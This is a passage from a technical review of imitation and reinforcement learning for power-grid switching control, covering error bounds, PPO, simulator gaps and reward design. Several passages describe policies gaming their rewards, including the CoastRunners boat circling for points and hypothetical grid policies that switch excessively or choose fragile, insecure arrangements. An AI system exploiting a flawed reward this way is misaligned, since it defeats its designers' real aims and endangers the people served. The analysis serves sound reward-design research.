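This is consistent with the older result. Ross and Bagnell start from an error rate per step and multiply it by the run length T to bound the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly, and their bound depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. A disagreement can still ruin the rest of the run, so one factor of T remains. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on this rate in general without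 further assumptions about the policies.

The result has three important conditions:

- The candidate policies must include the expert. If even the best candidate makes some errors, the standard analysis gives a term that grows as T² again.
- The policy must use the same model at every step. With a separate model for each step, the quadratic growth returns.
- The expert must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. With a stochastic expert and a cost at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T².

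Human operators probably fail the first and third conditions. No one can guarantee that a neural network can represent an operator's judgement, and the phone calls missing from the log make the recorded actions look partly random. A program that searches for the best switching action comes closer to meeting all three. In the experiments of Foster and colleagues, the experts were neural networks, and each imitator shared its expert's architecture, so it could represent the expert. Longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss in a walking simulation and an Atari game. The loss did increase with length in a task of closing nested brackets, where longer sequences need a more complex expert.

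### Continuous actions

A policy that learns from examples can match the expert exactly when it chooses one of 208 switching actions, but it will almost always be slightly off when it chooses a voltage setpoint, because setpoints are continuous. Results that count exact matches are not useful for setpoints, because they count even a tiny error as a mistake, and the policy makes one at almost every step.

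*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these tiny errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. In the paper's construction, the error when the learned policy runs for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times its error on the expert's data, up to a cap. After 100 steps, that factor is about 130. The proof uses two systems that a learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. Each is stable when left alone and under its own expert, but either expert's policy would destabilise the other system. A learner that doesn't know which system it controls can't imitate the expert well and also be sure of keeping the system stable.

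The result applies to policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state and add, at most, noise that is the same in every state. More complicated policies can avoid exponential error growth. A learner that knows how the system responds can also avoid it by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable. If the dynamics may be unstable, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that only has demonstrations. But behaviour cloning avoids it when the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

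Adding noise while the expert is in control can produce such a spread, because the data then include the expert's corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach. No grid company would add random switching to a live network, but it could do so in a simulator. Operators' differing habits may already provide some of the spread, so the disagreements that make a log hard to imitate could also make the policy more robust.

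Rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values doesn't reliably prevent imitation errors from accumulating. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that some learned rounding schemes have a low error on the expert's data but a much larger error when the policy is running, while simple bins perform better.

### Results from robotics in 2026

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several before looking again. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove that when a policy reacts to the current state, errors can grow by a factor of 2^T over T steps in the worst case, even if the system's response is smooth. If the policy predicts well from an observation k steps old, the factor is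 at most about (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps and k = 5, that is about 1,300 instead of about a million, ignoring constants. The older observation helps because fewer errors had accumulated when the robot made it.

In simulated tests on 90 tasks with human demonstrations, single-step policies succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time, chunked policies 89.2 per cent and policies using a delayed observation 94.0 per cent. Compounding errors explain only part of this gap. The human demonstrators often paused before changing direction, for instance, and the current state alone doesn't show a policy how long it has already waited. Delayed observations would work poorly on a grid, because measurements 25 minutes old wouldn't show a line that tripped five minutes ago.

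Researchers disagree about how much compounding matters in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) compared different amounts of data and found that compounding played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to the actions in twelve manipulation tasks and found that the errors often grew and that replanning rarely reversed the growth. Both findings can be true, because a policy with more data makes fewer errors, even if those errors still grow. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, adds that the low-level controller carrying out the policy's commands also affects how errors grow, so the set-up with the lowest validation loss may not fail least often.

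### Which control problems are exposed

Unstable systems are the most vulnerable to accumulating errors, because a small error grows before the policy can correct it, and demonstrations from a skilled expert seldom show large errors. Long sequences add to the risk because the policy has more chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake has more time to do harm. The policy can still work in either case if it can undo its errors and has seen examples of how to do so.

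Imitation errors are less of a problem for topology control than these results might suggest. At five-minute intervals, a wrong busbar split doesn't get worse by itself, and the policy can often reverse it after the cooldown, in which case u is a few steps. But if an overloaded line disconnects and its power moves to lines that are already heavily loaded, u rises to the rest of the day. The coupling at Landesbergen in 2006 was also reversible, but the line tripped before anyone reversed it.

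## Training by reinforcement learning in a simulator

Operators seldom take bad actions, so a policy that imitates them has few examples of where such actions lead. In reinforcement learning, the policy takes bad actions thousands of times and the simulator computes what follows. For example, the policy may split the wrong substation at 8:00 and black out the simulated grid at 17:00, after which training makes that split less likely. The policy trains on the states that its own actions produce, which removes the distribution shift that makes errors compound in imitation learning. However, errors in the simulator or the reward also shape what the policy learns.

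### The training loop

Take a test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, at 17:00 on a simulated winter day. The busiest line has a loading of 0.97. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The policy receives the state: line loadings, generation, consumption and the current connections.
2. It returns a probability for each action on its list, and the training program draws one action according to those probabilities. Suppose it draws a split of substation 4.
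3. The simulator applies the split, moves the clock to 17:05, reads in the new generation and demand, and computes the power flow on every line. The highest loading is now 0.88.
4. The reward function turns the result into a number. A common choice, 2 minus the highest loading, gives 1.12.
5. The program stores the state, the action and the reward. Once it has a batch of these, it adjusts the policy's parameters.

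The loop repeats until the scenario ends or the grid blacks out, and then another scenario begins. The random draw in the second step matters, because a policy that always took its current favourite would never find out whether something else works better. Training tries to maximise the expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T]

where the expectation E averages over the policy's random draws and over the scenarios of demand, wind and sun.

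Nearly all the grid designs that van der Sar and colleagues review call the policy only when loading exceeds a threshold, which averages 0.93. This speeds up training because the policy doesn't have to learn to do nothing when loading is low. With a high threshold, though, a simulated day contains few decisions, so collecting a batch takes longer.

Training in a simulator usually relies on model-free reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm uses only the states and rewards that the simulator outputs. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 studies that used the driving simulator CARLA, and more than 80 per cent of them were model-free. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write that the approach requires little more than a reward function and a definition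 of the states and actions, but that it needs a lot of data and has no intrinsic guarantees of stability or safety.

### Proximal policy optimisation

The most common algorithm for power grids is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), used in 11 of the 26 solutions surveyed by van der Sar and colleagues. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

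PPO first has to decide whether an action was any good. A high return isn't enough, because the action may have come at the start of an easy night. A second neural network therefore learns the value V(s), the return that the policy can expect from state s. The advantage of an action is how much better things went than this prediction:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose V was 60 at 17:00 and is 62 at 17:05. With γ at 0.99, splitting substation 4 has an advantage of 1.12 + 61.38 − 60 = 2.5, so training should make it more likely. In practice, PPO usually adds up such differences over several later steps, giving less weight to later ones, because the value network is unreliable early in training.

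The next problem is how much more likely to make it. The batch came from the old policy, and it says little about a very different one. If the program keeps adjusting the policy to the same batch, the policy can change so much that it gets worse. PPO limits this with the ratio w = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), which is 1 before any adjustment. It then maximises the average over the batch of

min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A )

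where the clip function replaces any w outside the range with the nearest end of it, and c is a small number such as 0.2.

Suppose the old policy gave the split a probability of 0.10. Raising this to 0.12 makes w equal to 1.2, and the term grows from 2.5 to 3.0. Raising it to 0.30 still gives 3.0, so going past 0.12 gains nothing on this batch. If the advantage were −2.5 instead, the term would stop improving once the probability fell to 0.08. But if the probability of that bad action rose to 0.30, perhaps as a side effect of changes made for other states, the minimum would be the unclipped value, −7.5. PPO thus limits the gain from moving a probability in the right direction but keeps the full penalty for moving it in the wrong one. The next batch starts from the new policy, so the policy can still change a lot over many batches.

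Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with c at 0.2, and the best variant that penalised large changes instead of clipping them averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random. The results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO had the best average over the whole of training in 30 games, but ACER, an older and more complicated algorithm, was ahead at the end of training in 28. PPO is appealing because it is simple and training with it seldom collapses.

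Its results still depend on its settings. When van der Sar and colleagues changed a few of them, such as the number of passes over each batch, a different choice of input data performed best. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about what information a grid policy needs.

### Cutting 66,810 actions to a few hundred

On a test grid with 36 substations, the policy could choose among 66,810 ways to reconfigure a single substation, and on one with 118 substations, among 72,957. The count barely rises because a few large substations account for most of the options. A substation with 17 elements has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible arrangements. Training can't explore that many actions. Van der Sar and colleagues used runs of 100,000 decisions for most of their experiments on a small grid. In a run of that length, the policy would try each of the 66,810 actions about 1.5 times on average, in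 whatever state the grid happened to be. With 208 actions, it would try each about 480 times.

Simple rules are the most transparent way to shorten the list of actions. One rule requires that any busbar in use connect at least two elements, one of them a line. A stricter rule requires two lines, so that losing one doesn't cut the busbar off. On the 14-substation grid, the first rule reduces 178 actions to 133, and the stricter rule reduces them to 73. But on the 36-substation grid, the stricter rule still leaves 65,985 actions, since almost any arrangement of a very large substation satisfies it.

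For larger grids, most teams use a search program. It runs through many simulated days, tries every action whenever a line is in danger, and takes the one that gives the lowest maximum loading. The designers keep the actions it chose most often. One team got its list of 208 actions this way, and a later team that also simulated line outages during the search got 508. For the 118-substation grid, another list combined 2,000 actions from a search with 30 that experts at RTE selected.

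A search that looks only one step ahead to list the actions available to the policy will drop any action that helps only in combination with another. The search is also an algorithmic expert that shapes the policy before reinforcement learning starts, even where the designers use no imitation. The 3,266 remedies that Donnot and colleagues extracted from the French archive could in principle serve as the list instead, and operators would then at least recognise every action the policy proposed.

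The winners of a 2020 competition let their policy choose from 66,674 actions instead of restricting it to a short list. Their network had an output for nearly every element of the larger substations, giving the busbar that element should be on. The number of outputs therefore grows linearly with the number of elements, rather than exponentially as in designs with an output for every arrangement.

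The best length for the list of actions depends on the conditions the policy will face. In van der Sar and colleagues' experiments on the 14-substation grid, PPO completed 78.6 per cent of the four-week test scenarios with 133 actions, but only 27 per cent with nine. When an opponent attacked lines, policies trained under attack lasted longer with the nine actions (about 1.9 days) than with the 133 (about 1.6 days), probably because the nine were chosen for connections that survive the loss of a line.

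### Emergencies that the logs lack

A simulator can disconnect any line at any time, so a policy can be trained on outages that the grid company has never recorded. The simplest method is to draw outages at random. But if only two of a grid's 59 lines are dangerous to lose, a random draw picks one of them about once in 30 outages, and most of the training is wasted on harmless ones.

An adversarial opponent concentrates on the dangerous cases. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) proposed an opponent for Grid2Op that follows a fixed policy. They used it to examine policies that competitors had submitted to RTE, and some of the policies trained against an opponent acted preventively. This matters because the French counterfactual search tended to miss preventive actions in the logs.

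The opponent can also learn. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an opponent trained by reinforcement learning to do as much damage as possible. The grid policy π then trains against the opponent ν, which amounts to looking for

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

In one scenario from the paper, the original policy leaves a line overloaded at the first step, the grid becomes unstable at the sixth, and a blackout soon follows. The same policy with adversarial training spreads the load better and keeps the grid running. This single scenario illustrates how adversarial training can help, but doesn't show how often it does.

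The broader evidence is less encouraging. Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO policies with and without an opponent on the 14-substation grid. Under attack, the policy trained with the opponent survived about 1.6 of 28 days, compared with about 1.3 for the other. Without attacks, it survived about 16 days, compared with 24 for the other. The two policies used different learning settings, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference. The opponent may also have been too strong for the policy to learn much from its attacks, since de Jong and colleagues had found that the grid becomes almost impossible to operate without certain lines.

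An opponent is also limited to the moves the simulator offers. If those are all line outages, the policy gets no practice with a failed generator, a faulty measurement or a call for help from a neighbouring operator.

### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose a policy does well in the simulator. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much worse the same policy can do on the real grid. It assumes that the simulator and the real grid have the same states, actions and discount factor, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. In any state, and for any policy, the two rewards may differ by at most ε_R. The simulator may also put a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states, again at most, in any state and for any policy. If V is the policy's value on the real grid and V̂ its value in the simulator, then

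|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that still count. With γ at 0.99 it is 100 steps, or a little over eight hours. An error in the reward is multiplied by the horizon, but an error in the dynamics is multiplied by nearly the square of the horizon, because it puts the simulation in a wrong state that affects every later reward.

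Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the classic bound is too pessimistic when errors are large. It counts as if the simulator could go wrong afresh at every step, although a simulation that has already left the real path can't leave it again. After t steps, at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of the probability is still shared. Their version is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

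With γ at 0.99 and a perfect reward, the highest possible value is 100, and the two bounds compare as follows.

| Probability on wrong next states (δ) | Classic bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1 per cent | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5 per cent | 495 | 83.2 |

No one can improve the second bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. The example has a good state with a reward of 1 and a bad state with a reward of 0. In one system the good state lasts forever, while in the other it changes to the bad state with probability δ at each step. A grid simulator that omits a rare failure is similar. If the real grid has a 0.1 per cent chance per step of a blackout that the simulator can't produce, a day that looks safe in simulation has a 25 per cent chance of a blackout.

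The same reasoning works for a day of T steps without discounting. The probability that the simulation has left the real path by step t is at most tδ, and each step off the path adds at most 1 to the error. Summing over the day gives a bound of δT(T − 1)/2, which again grows with the square of the horizon. For 288 steps and a δ of 0.001, the bound is about 41, or about 38 if we account for the simulation leaving the path only once.

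The quadratic bound for imitation gives almost the same figure for a policy that disagrees with its expert at one step in a thousand, if the mistakes are spread evenly over the day. Reinforcement learning avoids that bound but has a quadratic bound of its own, because in both proofs a small chance of going wrong at each step is multiplied by the number of steps that remain.

An engineer can estimate imitation's error rate on held-out logs and usually reduce it by adding demonstrations. More training does not reduce the simulator's error, which has to be small for every state and action that the policy might use, including busbar splits that no operator has tried. The imitation bound measures loss against the expert, while the simulation lemma can measure it against the best possible policy. Lobel and Parr show that the loss against the best policy is at most twice the lemma's bound, because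 the simulator may undervalue that policy and overvalue the one that training selects. If the simulator is accurate enough, the trained policy can still outperform any operator.

These numbers are not forecasts. A load-flow program is nearly deterministic, so if it puts a current at 1,795 amperes when the real one is 1,796, the predicted and real states don't overlap and δ is 1. The lemma then gives no guarantee, even though the simulator is excellent. Versions of the lemma for smooth systems measure the distance between the two states instead, but a grid isn't smooth at the current that trips a line, which is where smoothness matters most.

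The worst-case error over all states can also overstate the problem. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the simulator. An error in a part of the grid that the policy never uses doesn't affect this average. But training can steer the policy towards the simulator's errors. If the simulator underestimates the loading after a certain split, that split earns more reward than it should, so the policy learns to favour it.

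### What grid simulators leave out

The largest grid in most of this research has 118 substations and 186 lines, whereas the French archive covers more than 11,000 lines. Results already vary between experiments on the small grids, so they may well not carry over to a grid 60 times the size.

Grid2Op simplifies the substations even more. Until a recent version, every simulated substation had exactly two busbars, and van der Sar and colleagues knew of no one who had yet trained a policy with a different number. Real substations vary in how many busbars they have and which breakers connect them, and those breakers determine which arrangements an operator can reach and in what order.

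In the simulator, every line follows the same protection rule, which also disconnects the line immediately if the overload is extreme. On a real line, the devices at each end can have different settings, as they did between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf. The five-minute step is a bigger simplification, because the 2006 break-up of the European grid took less time than one step. A policy that acts every five minutes would have had no chance to respond once the first line had tripped.

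Finally, the simulated network changes only through maintenance and outages, while a grid company also builds lines and rebuilds substations. A policy that takes a fixed list of 186 line loadings as input has no input for a new line. Van der Sar and colleagues say that transferring a trained policy to new grid configurations is unexplored in reinforcement learning for grids, and that the gap between test cases and real grids is a significant open problem. Driving policies face the same difficulty even though their simulator is much more detailed. Delavari and colleagues still list transfer from simulation to the road among the persistent challenges.

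### Calibration and domain randomisation

Engineers can narrow the reality gap by calibrating the simulator. They replay recorded states and actions, compare the simulated next state with the measured one, and adjust uncertain quantities, such as line resistances, to minimize the difference. A grid company has the measurements for this, but outside researchers mostly don't.

Calibration works best near the operators' usual actions, because that is where there are data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second form of the lemma for a model learned from recorded data. In this form, the error has two parts, the model's error on those data and the new policy's departure from the policy that produced them. A calibrated simulator is therefore less reliable for testing a policy whose switching differs more from the operators'. For models learned entirely from data,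 researchers often respond by simulating only a few steps at a time, say fewer than ten. A load-flow program can safely run for longer because it is based on known physics, but its uncertain parts, such as protection settings, have the same weakness.

Domain randomisation deals with quantities that will stay unknown by drawing them at random from a plausible range at the start of each run, so that the policy trains on many versions of the simulator. If ξ stands for the unknown quantities, training maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over the draws. Suppose the engineers had known only that the protection at Wehrendorf would trip somewhere between 2,000 and 3,000 amperes. A policy trained with the setting fixed at 3,000 might run the line at 2,500. With the setting drawn at random, the line would trip in about half of the runs at that current, and the policy would learn to keep the current lower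 where it could.

Whoever sets up the training has to choose how widely to vary the simulator's quantities. Too narrow a range leaves out the real grid, while a very wide one makes the policy cautious everywhere, so that it spends money guarding against dangers that don't exist. A policy can also improve the average score while failing completely in some simulators. If it gains 3 per cent in 98 of 100 simulators and scores zero in the other two, it still comes out ahead. Drawing each quantity independently also produces grids that could never exist, such as one where every line is weak at once. Randomisation only varies what the simulator already contains, so varying the resistances won't teach a policy about voltage collapse if the simulator doesn't compute it.

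### When the reward is wrong

Even with a perfect simulator, the reward can be wrong. The simulation lemma multiplies the reward error ε_R by the horizon only once, so the error does fairly little harm as long as ε_R is small. But a reward that omits something important can be wrong by its full range.

The reward described at the start of this section is 2 minus the highest line loading. Several grid teams have used a version in which the reward drops to 2 minus twice the highest loading once that loading reaches 0.95. In both versions, the reward depends only on the most loaded line.

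Such a policy may switch far too often. Suppose a substation has two good arrangements. The highest loading is 0.80 in one and 0.79 in the other, and small shifts in demand reverse the order every 15 minutes. A policy that always moves to the better arrangement earns 0.005 more reward per step on average than one that stays put. Over a day this adds 1.44 to a total of about 347, or 0.4 per cent, but requires 96 switching operations. At that rate, a breaker that lasts for 20,000 operations would wear out in about seven months.

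An activation threshold prevents this case, and so does a small penalty for each operation. Each switch in the example gains 0.01 for three steps, so a penalty of 0.05 outweighs the gain. This penalty still leaves a strong incentive to relieve a real overload, because bringing a line from 1.02 down to 0.90 raises the reward from −0.04 to 1.10 in a single step. The winners of a 2023 competition discouraged action much more strongly, with a bonus of 4 whenever the policy did nothing. Ignoring a line at 1.2 then scores 3.6 immediately, while relieving it to 0.8 scores 1.2. Their policy still had a reason to act, because a blackout ends the bonuses, but it could learn this only from what happened in later steps.

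The reward can also be higher for a less secure grid. Suppose three lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, feed a town that uses 120. With the town's busbars coupled, the lines carry 60, 30 and 30 megawatts. If any one of them fails, the other two can take over, with at most 80 megawatts on either. The policy can split the substation so that the first line alone feeds 50 megawatts of demand and the other two share the remaining 70. The highest loading falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and the reward rises from 1.40 to 1.50. But the grid is no longer N-1 secure, because a fault on the first line now cuts off part of the town.

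Adding outages to the training doesn't necessarily correct this. Suppose the program subtracts 300 for a blackout, as some grid teams do, and γ is 0.99. The split still gives a higher expected return if the first line fails less than about once in 15 days. Real lines fail much less often than that, so a policy trained on realistic outage rates would choose the fragile arrangement. N-1 security is a strict rule, and a policy that maximises an average will break it whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. This is a reason to train with an opponent that causes outages far more often than they occur on real grids.

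A reward included with Grid2Op, which adds up the spare capacity of all the lines, also wrongly prefers the split, by 2.51 to 2.46. A reward for low energy losses would keep the busbars coupled if the lines have the same ratio of resistance to reactance, because the current then already divides in the way that minimizes losses. That choice would be right only by coincidence, because the reward doesn't account for security.

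Policies have exploited such gaps. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a policy trained to steer a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The policy instead circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The researchers had to watch the boat to see the problem because the score did not reveal it.

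Grid experiments so far give little sign that the choice of reward matters, but they didn't test for this kind of failure. van der Sar and colleagues compared six rewards on the 14-substation grid. Without an opponent, the policies completed between 72 and 81 per cent of the test scenarios, and a reward of 1 for every step survived worked about as well as the others. Policies trained under attack varied more, surviving between 45 and 74 per cent of the steps when the attacks stopped. These figures don't measure whether the grid would have withstood the next failure, so a policy that supplied half a town through one line would score well as long as that line held.

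The most direct fix is to include the rule in the reward by simulating the loss of each line at every step and scoring the worst result. On the 118-substation grid, this takes 187 load-flow calculations per step instead of one, and reinforcement learning already needs a great deal of data. One team that checked for outages while selecting and demonstrating actions tested only a chosen subset of the lines, which makes the calculation manageable but relies on someone having chosen the right lines.

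## Methods that combine demonstrations and simulation

A grid policy that starts reinforcement learning from scratch chooses its first actions at random, and on a heavily loaded grid most random switching makes the situation worse. The simulated grid soon blacks out, so the policy rarely runs long enough to learn what works. A cloned policy starts with sensible actions, but cloning doesn't test whether other actions would work better. Several methods combine the two approaches, differing mainly in what the expert supplies and how long it influences the policy.

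### Imitation first, reinforcement learning afterwards

Binbinchen, a team from Huawei, came second in one track of the 2020 L2RPN competition with a policy trained in four stages. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues later rebuilt the software and refined the method in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023). The test grid had 36 substations and nearly 67,000 topology actions.

1. A search program called the Teacher draws up the list of 208 actions by trying every action whenever a line loading passes 0.925. Of the 208, 146 came from ordinary runs and 62 from runs in which the program also disconnected important lines.
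2. The Tutor takes whichever of the 208 actions gives the lowest maximum loading, which is much faster than searching all of them. It acts when a loading passes 0.9, and the program records each state and the action chosen.
3. The Junior, a neural network, learns to imitate the Tutor by behaviour cloning.
4. The Senior starts as a copy of the Junior and continues training with PPO.

The expert here is an algorithm that queries the simulator, and the main element taken from human practice is a hand-written rule to reconnect a line as soon as its cooldown ends. The team wrote that it started with imitation because the system is so fragile that almost every action tried in early random exploration leads to a negative reward. AI4REALNET's *MORL Extension of PPO for L2RPN (Grid2Op)* reproduces these notes.

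The last stage trains the Senior with PPO, which takes later rewards into account, whereas the Tutor evaluates actions only one step ahead. The Senior can therefore learn to allow a slightly higher loading now if that makes the evening safer.

The rebuilt Junior chose the Tutor's action in only about 37 per cent of states, but that action was among its top 20 in 92 per cent. Exact agreement isn't essential, because several actions often have nearly the same effect. The finished program also simulates actions in order of the Senior's probabilities until it finds one that works, so a policy that ranks actions well is good enough.

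*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* uses an imitation stage in which the training target for each action is proportional to exp((1 − ρ)/0.01), where ρ is the maximum loading after the action. If three actions bring the loading to 0.85, 0.86 and 0.90, their targets are about 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent. Ordinary cloning would set them to 100, 0 and 0 per cent, treating the second action as no better than the third.

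Lehna and colleagues changed the expert to account for N-1 security. For every action, their Tutor also simulates the loss of each line in a chosen subset, then selects the action with the lowest peak loading across these outages. Suppose the highest loading under split A is 0.85 with the grid intact and 1.10 after the worst outage, while under split B it is 0.90 and 0.98. The original Tutor would select A, and the new one would select B. The search produced 300 additional actions, and testing them all against ten outages would take 3,000 load-flow calculations for a single decision.

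Lehna and colleagues found that the Senior behaved much like the Tutor it had imitated, even though it never received N-1 security as a goal. Imitation can therefore teach a rule that would take too much computation to include in the reward. But nothing in PPO preserves the rule, so further training will gradually remove it if breaking it increases the reward.

The start of PPO training is also risky because the Junior supplies a policy but no value network. The first advantage estimates are therefore mostly noise and can undo what the Junior learned. The team also warned that the Senior could overfit. When Lehna and colleagues ran the original Senior on a newer version of Grid2Op, it performed poorly with all thirty random seeds. They don't explain why, but moving from a simulator to a real grid is presumably a much bigger change than a software update.

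### Penalising departures from the expert

One way to stop the policy from forgetting is to keep the expert in the objective. In road driving, for instance, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, retained a cloning loss during reinforcement learning to prevent collapse. The more general form subtracts a penalty from the expected return:

maximise J(π) − β · E[ Σ γᵗ D(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_E(·|sₜ)) ]

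Here π_E is a model of the expert, usually a cloned policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_E(a|s)), summed over the actions. It is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities and grows as they become more different. The simulator supplies the return, and the weight β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for differing from π_E.

For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π_E(a|s) · exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the return that follows the action. Suppose operators relieve a certain overload with split A 90 per cent of the time and with split B 10 per cent, and B's return is one point higher than A's in the simulator. With β at 10, the policy chooses B 11 per cent of the time, close to the operators' rate. With β at 1 it chooses B 23 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.1 nearly always.

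The penalty is much harsher on actions that operators almost never take. If π_E gives an action a probability of one in a million and β is 1, the action's return must be about 14 points higher than A's for the policy to choose the two equally often. This guards against strange actions that look good only because the simulator is wrong, but it also suppresses strange actions that would have worked.

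A poor model of the expert can disrupt training. Suppose the policy chooses a voltage setpoint that differs from the expert model's by 1 per cent. This difference adds 0.125 to the penalty if the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, but 1,250 if the standard deviation is 0.02 per cent. Neural networks can be this overconfident in states without demonstrations, where their predictions are least reliable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) showed that several common kinds of expert model can make training slow and unstable. A non-parametric model, which predicts directly from the stored demonstrations, avoided the problem.

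### Racing drivers as a constraint

Choosing β by hand takes many trials. Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*. They fixed how closely a simulated racing car must follow professional drivers and let the training program adjust β. Several of them work at Porsche, where engineers want a simulated driver to test suspension and other settings, and a fast policy that drives like no human would be useless for that.

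The policy receives one reward for progress along the track and another for staying near a driving line based on the professionals' laps. The weight on the second reward rises when the car strays too far from the line on average and falls when it stays closer than necessary. This constrains where the car goes, but not how the policy uses the pedals. Training began with behaviour cloning on about three million recorded states and continued with 100 million steps of PPO in a detailed simulator. The policy network also predicted the car's path a short way ahead, and the program rewarded good predicted paths so that entering a corner too fast would affect the reward earlier.

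| Method | Track A | Track B | Track C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted weight, with path prediction | 66.23 s, 0.29 m | 66.89 s, 0.24 m | 69.69 s, 0.30 m |
| Fixed weight | 66.96 s, 0.45 m | 67.06 s, 0.27 m | 69.32 s, 0.73 m |
| Learned imitation reward | 66.78 s, 0.13 m | 67.40 s, 0.08 m | 69.82 s, 0.15 m |
| No imitation reward | 67.21 s, 0.77 m | 67.46 s, 0.71 m | 69.91 s, 0.97 m |

The times are averages of the best laps over repeated training runs, and the distances are average offsets from the reference line. The learned imitation reward stayed closer to the drivers on all three tracks, and the fixed weight was faster on track C, so the abstract's claim of better performance and better imitation than the alternatives is too strong. The new method is better described as a good compromise. It was also the only method with path prediction, so the table can't show how much the constraint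 itself contributed.

A separate test of the weight is more informative. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the best laps averaged 66.12 seconds at an offset of 0.38 metres. With a weight of 1.6, they averaged 66.23 seconds at 0.27 metres, so moving 11 centimetres closer to the drivers added about a tenth of a second. In qualifying, less than two tenths typically separate first place from second. With automatic adjustment, the best laps averaged 66.16 seconds at 0.26 metres, about as close to the drivers as with the weight of 1.6 and only 0.04 seconds slower than with the weight of 0.5.

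The policies trained without an imitation reward were the slowest on every track. The demonstrations evidently helped the others learn to drive fast laps, so for much of training, imitating the drivers did not conflict with learning to beat them.

However, because the requirement applies to an average, a policy can meet it by following the drivers closely on easy stretches and departing from them in difficult corners. A grid policy under the same kind of constraint could imitate operators through a quiet week and then do something unfamiliar in an emergency.

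### Inferring what the expert wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind an expert's actions. It searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, or nearly so, and then trains a policy to maximise that reward. The expert only has to supply behaviour, but the usual methods also need a simulator to find out what a policy would do under each candidate reward. The approach is attractive because goals may stay the same when the right actions change. For example, an operator still wants to keep the grid secure after a new power line changes which switch to use.

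Unfortunately, behaviour doesn't determine the reward. If every state earns zero, all policies are optimal, including the operators'. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Nor does adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over a long run these additions cancel in pairs,

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀)

and no action can change the starting state.

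The more dangerous ambiguity arises when two rewards both fit every action in the log but differ in situations the log doesn't cover. If operators keep the busbars coupled in the town fed by three similar lines, a reward for N-1 security explains their behaviour, but so does a reward for low energy losses. If the company then replaces one line with a cable that has a different ratio of resistance to reactance, the two rewards may favour different actions. The log doesn't show which aim the operators had, and if they were protecting security, a policy that minimises losses may give it up.

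Maximum-entropy methods narrow the choice of reward function by assuming that the expert picks a course of action with probability proportional to exp(return). If operators choose split A nine times as often as split B, A's return must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, which excludes the all-zero reward. But under the same assumption, inconsistent choices imply near-indifference, even when B was clearly right on one day in ten because of a telephone call missing from the log.

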